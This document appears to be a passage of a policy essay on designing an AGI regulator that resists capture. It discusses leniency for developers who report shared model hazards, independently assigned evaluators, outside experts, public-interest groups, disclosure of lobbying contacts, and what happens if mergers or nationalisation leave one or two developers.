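Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members all know about an illegal agreement and want to hide it. The US Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first company that reports a cartel, if it meets certain conditions. After the department made the offer more generous and more certain in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

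A European case is a closer parallel to AI safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler had reported the arrangement and paid no fine.

An AGI regulator could offer similar leniency for hazards that developers share. Suppose two developers know that their models have the same dangerous flaw, and the law requires them to report it. The fine for hiding it is 100, and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it on its own. The first developer to report pays only 10, and the regulator then catches the other, which pays 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first.

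| A developer's expected fine | Competitor stays silent | Competitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| It stays silent | 20 | 100 |
| It reports, and the first to report pays 10 | 10 | 55 |
| It reports, and the first to report pays 30 | 30 | 65 |

When the first to report pays 10, reporting is cheaper whatever the competitor does, so both developers should report. When the first to report pays 30, it is cheaper for both to stay silent, at an average cost of 20, and they could keep this up if they trusted each other. But a developer that thought its competitor had more than about a 22% chance of reporting would still do better to report. The regulator can make developers less sure of each other's silence by making it easy to report in secret.

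Leniency works only if the regulator has a real chance of detecting the flaw itself. If that chance were only 5%, silence would cost a developer 5 on average, so even a fine of 10 for the first to report would be too high to encourage reporting. Publicity can also discourage reports. Suppose news of the flaw would cost each developer 15 in lost sales. Reporting would then cost 25, while joint silence would cost 23 on average (a 20% chance of losing 115). Waiving the reporter's fine would reduce the cost of reporting to 15, making it worthwhile again.

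The members of a cartel have made an agreement, whereas two AI developers could discover the same flaw separately, and neither might know that the other had found it. The first to report the flaw could describe it but might not be able to prove that its competitor knew about it. Regular filings would help, because they show what each company had tested and when.

The rule could also reward a developer that sold a dangerous product for two years and then reported it just before a competitor did. To discourage this, the regulator could limit leniency to flaws reported within, say, 30 days of discovery, and refuse it to any company that had pressed others to keep quiet. Leniency should reduce only the fine for late reporting, and the developer should still have to fix the flaw and compensate anyone it harmed.

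### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

All these measures work better if someone outside the companies checks the evidence. Under several recent proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would usually choose and pay their own independent evaluators, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An evaluator that wants another contract would then have a reason to be lenient.

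An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Under the existing system, the plants hired and paid the auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when 59% actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the research. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

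Duflo and colleagues put a random half of the plants under new rules. They assigned each one an auditor at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, and sent another team to repeat 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. The researchers can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together.

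Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people. The old system already had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could disqualify any who cheated, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Licensing AI evaluators may not be enough either if developers still choose them.

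An AGI regulator could assign evaluators from a licensed pool and pay them through a levy on developers. A levy of 0.1% on a developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI would raise $10 million, as much as the federal testing center's current annual budget. If a second team repeated a random fifth of the tests, an evaluator that falsified one test would have a 20% chance of having it repeated, and one that falsified five would have a 67% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8⁵).

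An AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution measurement. Two competent teams may get different answers because they ask a model different questions, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either cheated. Assigning evaluators also gives the regulator more power, and a captured regulator could send the most lenient evaluators to the company it favours. Random assignment would reduce that risk.

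Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, prefer to let developers choose their regulator. The government would set the safety results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one but could switch to another. The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the government would revoke the licences of those that didn't achieve the required results. Hadfield and Clark think this competition would attract the money and talent to develop better ways of controlling AI, which government agencies rarely manage to do. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be a customer in this market.

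They recognise that private regulators might win developers' business by helping them cheat. Their main answer is for the government to measure results and credibly threaten to revoke the regulators' licences. This could work for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but catastrophes are too rare. A lenient regulator whose approvals carried a 1% chance of disaster each year would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, so the government couldn't distinguish it from a strict one by results alone.

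Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two warnings. Credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator had far too little money to supervise Boeing's certification of its own aircraft before two 737 MAX airliners crashed.

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. If an insurer covers losses up to $1 billion and wrongly puts the yearly chance of a loss that large at 1% instead of 2%, it undercharges by $10 million a year, which gives it a good reason to be careful. But it would pay the same $1 billion for a $1 trillion disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $999 billion.

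In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, the institute's founder, suggests that large businesses could also insist on audits before buying AI models. These businesses would care more about whether a model was safe for their own use than about whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

An evaluator may do business with the companies it rates even if no developer assigns or pays for a particular test. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its security platform, and their models did best in its cheating test. The company says every major frontier developer trusts it, so the overlap isn't evidence of bias, but a public regulator should require its evaluators to disclose such contracts.

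### Staff and outsiders who can disagree with every developer

When all the developers agree on something, such as limits on a government's power to block models, the regulator needs other people who know enough to disagree. David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration during its investigation of tobacco, recalled that officials didn't fully understand what they were looking for, so they couldn't challenge the companies' answers. He made sure the team included someone who had worked for the tobacco industry.

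Former AI researchers could do the same job for an AGI regulator. They know which tests a company would run before a release and what its records should look like. Even under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would need more experts of its own to oversee the private regulators. But these experts may share the industry's outlook or want to return to jobs in the industry. The regulator could pay them well and bar them from working for a developer for, say, two years after they leave, though a longer ban might put good people off.

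Current employees can report problems even when no company will. In 2003 a tip from an insider led New York's attorney general to illegal trading in mutual funds, and federal officials then opened an investigation of the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids nuclear companies to punish employees who report violations to the agency, or to make settlements that would stop employees from talking to it. Employees of AI developers could reveal a hazard that every developer wanted to hide, so an AGI regulator would need to give them protections at least this strong.

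Public-interest groups could also have a formal role, as Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their proposal, a group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with a company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. The group would act as a check on both the regulator and the company, because a company that captured the regulator would still have to persuade the group or capture it too.

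Advocacy groups criticised Anthropic's federal draft only after somebody leaked it. If they took part in the negotiations over an AGI regulator's rules, they could raise such objections before officials and developers settled the wording. They would need technical staff to do this well, and some of the levy on developers could pay for that staff, provided the developers had no say in which groups received the money.

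A public-interest group may be captured as well, especially in AI, where people connected with the developers fund some of the advocacy. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the position, so a group that becomes too friendly with the industry can lose it. A group can also be too hostile and block a good agreement because its donors want conflict. Giving a group access to all the regulator's information would be too dangerous where it includes instructions for making a weapon. In such cases, a few of the group's experts could get security clearance and read the documents on the regulator's premises.

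### Published contacts and limits on joint positions

A regulator that talks to companies in private may learn more from them, but the public can't see what they ask for in return. Coglianese and colleagues think American law has moved too far towards openness, and they would leave some room for private contact because, if every conversation became public, firms would know who had talked and could punish them.

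An AGI regulator could treat developers' evidence differently from their requests. If a developer warns that a competitor's model has a dangerous flaw, the regulator has good reason to keep the source secret. But if a developer asks it to weaken a rule, the public should know who asked and for what. The regulator could publish the date and subject of every meeting and the changes each company requested, but keep technical evidence confidential until it had dealt with the danger.

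The record of private contacts should begin before the regulator publishes a draft rule. According to Coglianese and colleagues, American agencies generally have to document these contacts only after that point, so interest groups have learned to do much of their lobbying earlier. Officials' notes are also often brief and formulaic. A developer could still avoid the record by sending a former colleague of the official to speak to the official privately over dinner.

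Competition law can help keep the developers' positions separate, up to a point. In the 1960s, the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. A 1969 settlement barred the companies from agreeing to hold back the technology and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Officials could then ask each company what it could achieve, instead of hearing one answer from the whole industry.

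American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, even when they want rules that would limit competition. An AGI regulator therefore probably couldn't forbid developers to take a joint position on a bill. It could refuse to accept a trade association's answers in place of each developer's own, and forbid developers to coordinate the evidence they were legally required to submit. Developers that independently wanted the same thing could still ask for it separately.

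The limits shouldn't discourage developers from working together on safety. A company that feared a lawsuit might withhold the kind of warning that members of the Frontier Model Forum now share. The regulator could publish a list of subjects that developers may discuss, including new attacks, dangerous behaviour and ways to fix a flaw. It could forbid agreements to delay a safeguard, withhold a test result or give officials the same estimate of a rule's cost. It should also receive a copy of each warning that developers share.

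The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a good precedent for this kind of cooperation. Governments first required companies to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, then set up a panel where the companies could pool their expertise. The new chemicals and processes that resulted helped cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%. Companies had a reason to share solutions because they could no longer hope to avoid the limit. If they had met before the limit was set, to decide how large a cut was possible, they would have had a reason to say that only a small one was.

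### If mergers or nationalisation leave one or two developers

Mergers, bankruptcies or a government takeover could leave only one or two frontier developers. The measures that rely on competition would then weaken or stop working.

| Measure | With two developers | With one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filings | A gap in one may still stand out | No comparison, but penalties still work |
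| Competitors' comments | The applicant knows who the critic is | None |
| Comparison of results | Both can avoid improving | Only with older or foreign models |
| Leniency | Works unless the two trust each other | Only employees are left to report |
| Assigned evaluators | Work | Work, but depend on one company for their careers |
| Experts and public-interest groups | Work | Become the main source of disagreement |
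| Published contacts and separate positions | Both still matter | Only published contacts matter |

The leniency example works with only two developers, but two would find it easier than five to keep a secret. In the case where the first to report pays 30, a developer would report if it saw more than about a 22% chance of a competitor reporting. If each competitor independently had a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one did would be 34% with four competitors but only 10% with one.

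Letting developers choose among private regulators would also become less practical. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three AI companies would hardly support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several customers and must be able to lose some of them. A private regulator whose only customer was the last remaining developer would risk losing all its income if it offended that developer. Evaluators could remain independent even then if the public regulator assigned them and they were paid from public funds or a fixed levy.

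Nationalisation creates a different problem, because the government would own the company it was supposed to regulate. Fines would only move money from one public account to another, and officials might see a safety finding as an embarrassment to the government. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AGI regulator would need the same separation, with its own budget, a right to report directly to the legislature and the power to stop a government project.

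A government project would probably also be secret. Public-interest groups might lose their access, and employees who spoke up could face prosecution instead of dismissal. Legislators would have to arrange in advance for outside experts with security clearance and a protected way for employees to report dangers to the regulator. They would also do well to build the regulator's staff, tests and archive of comparable results while several developers are still competing, since it would be much harder to start once only one developer remained.
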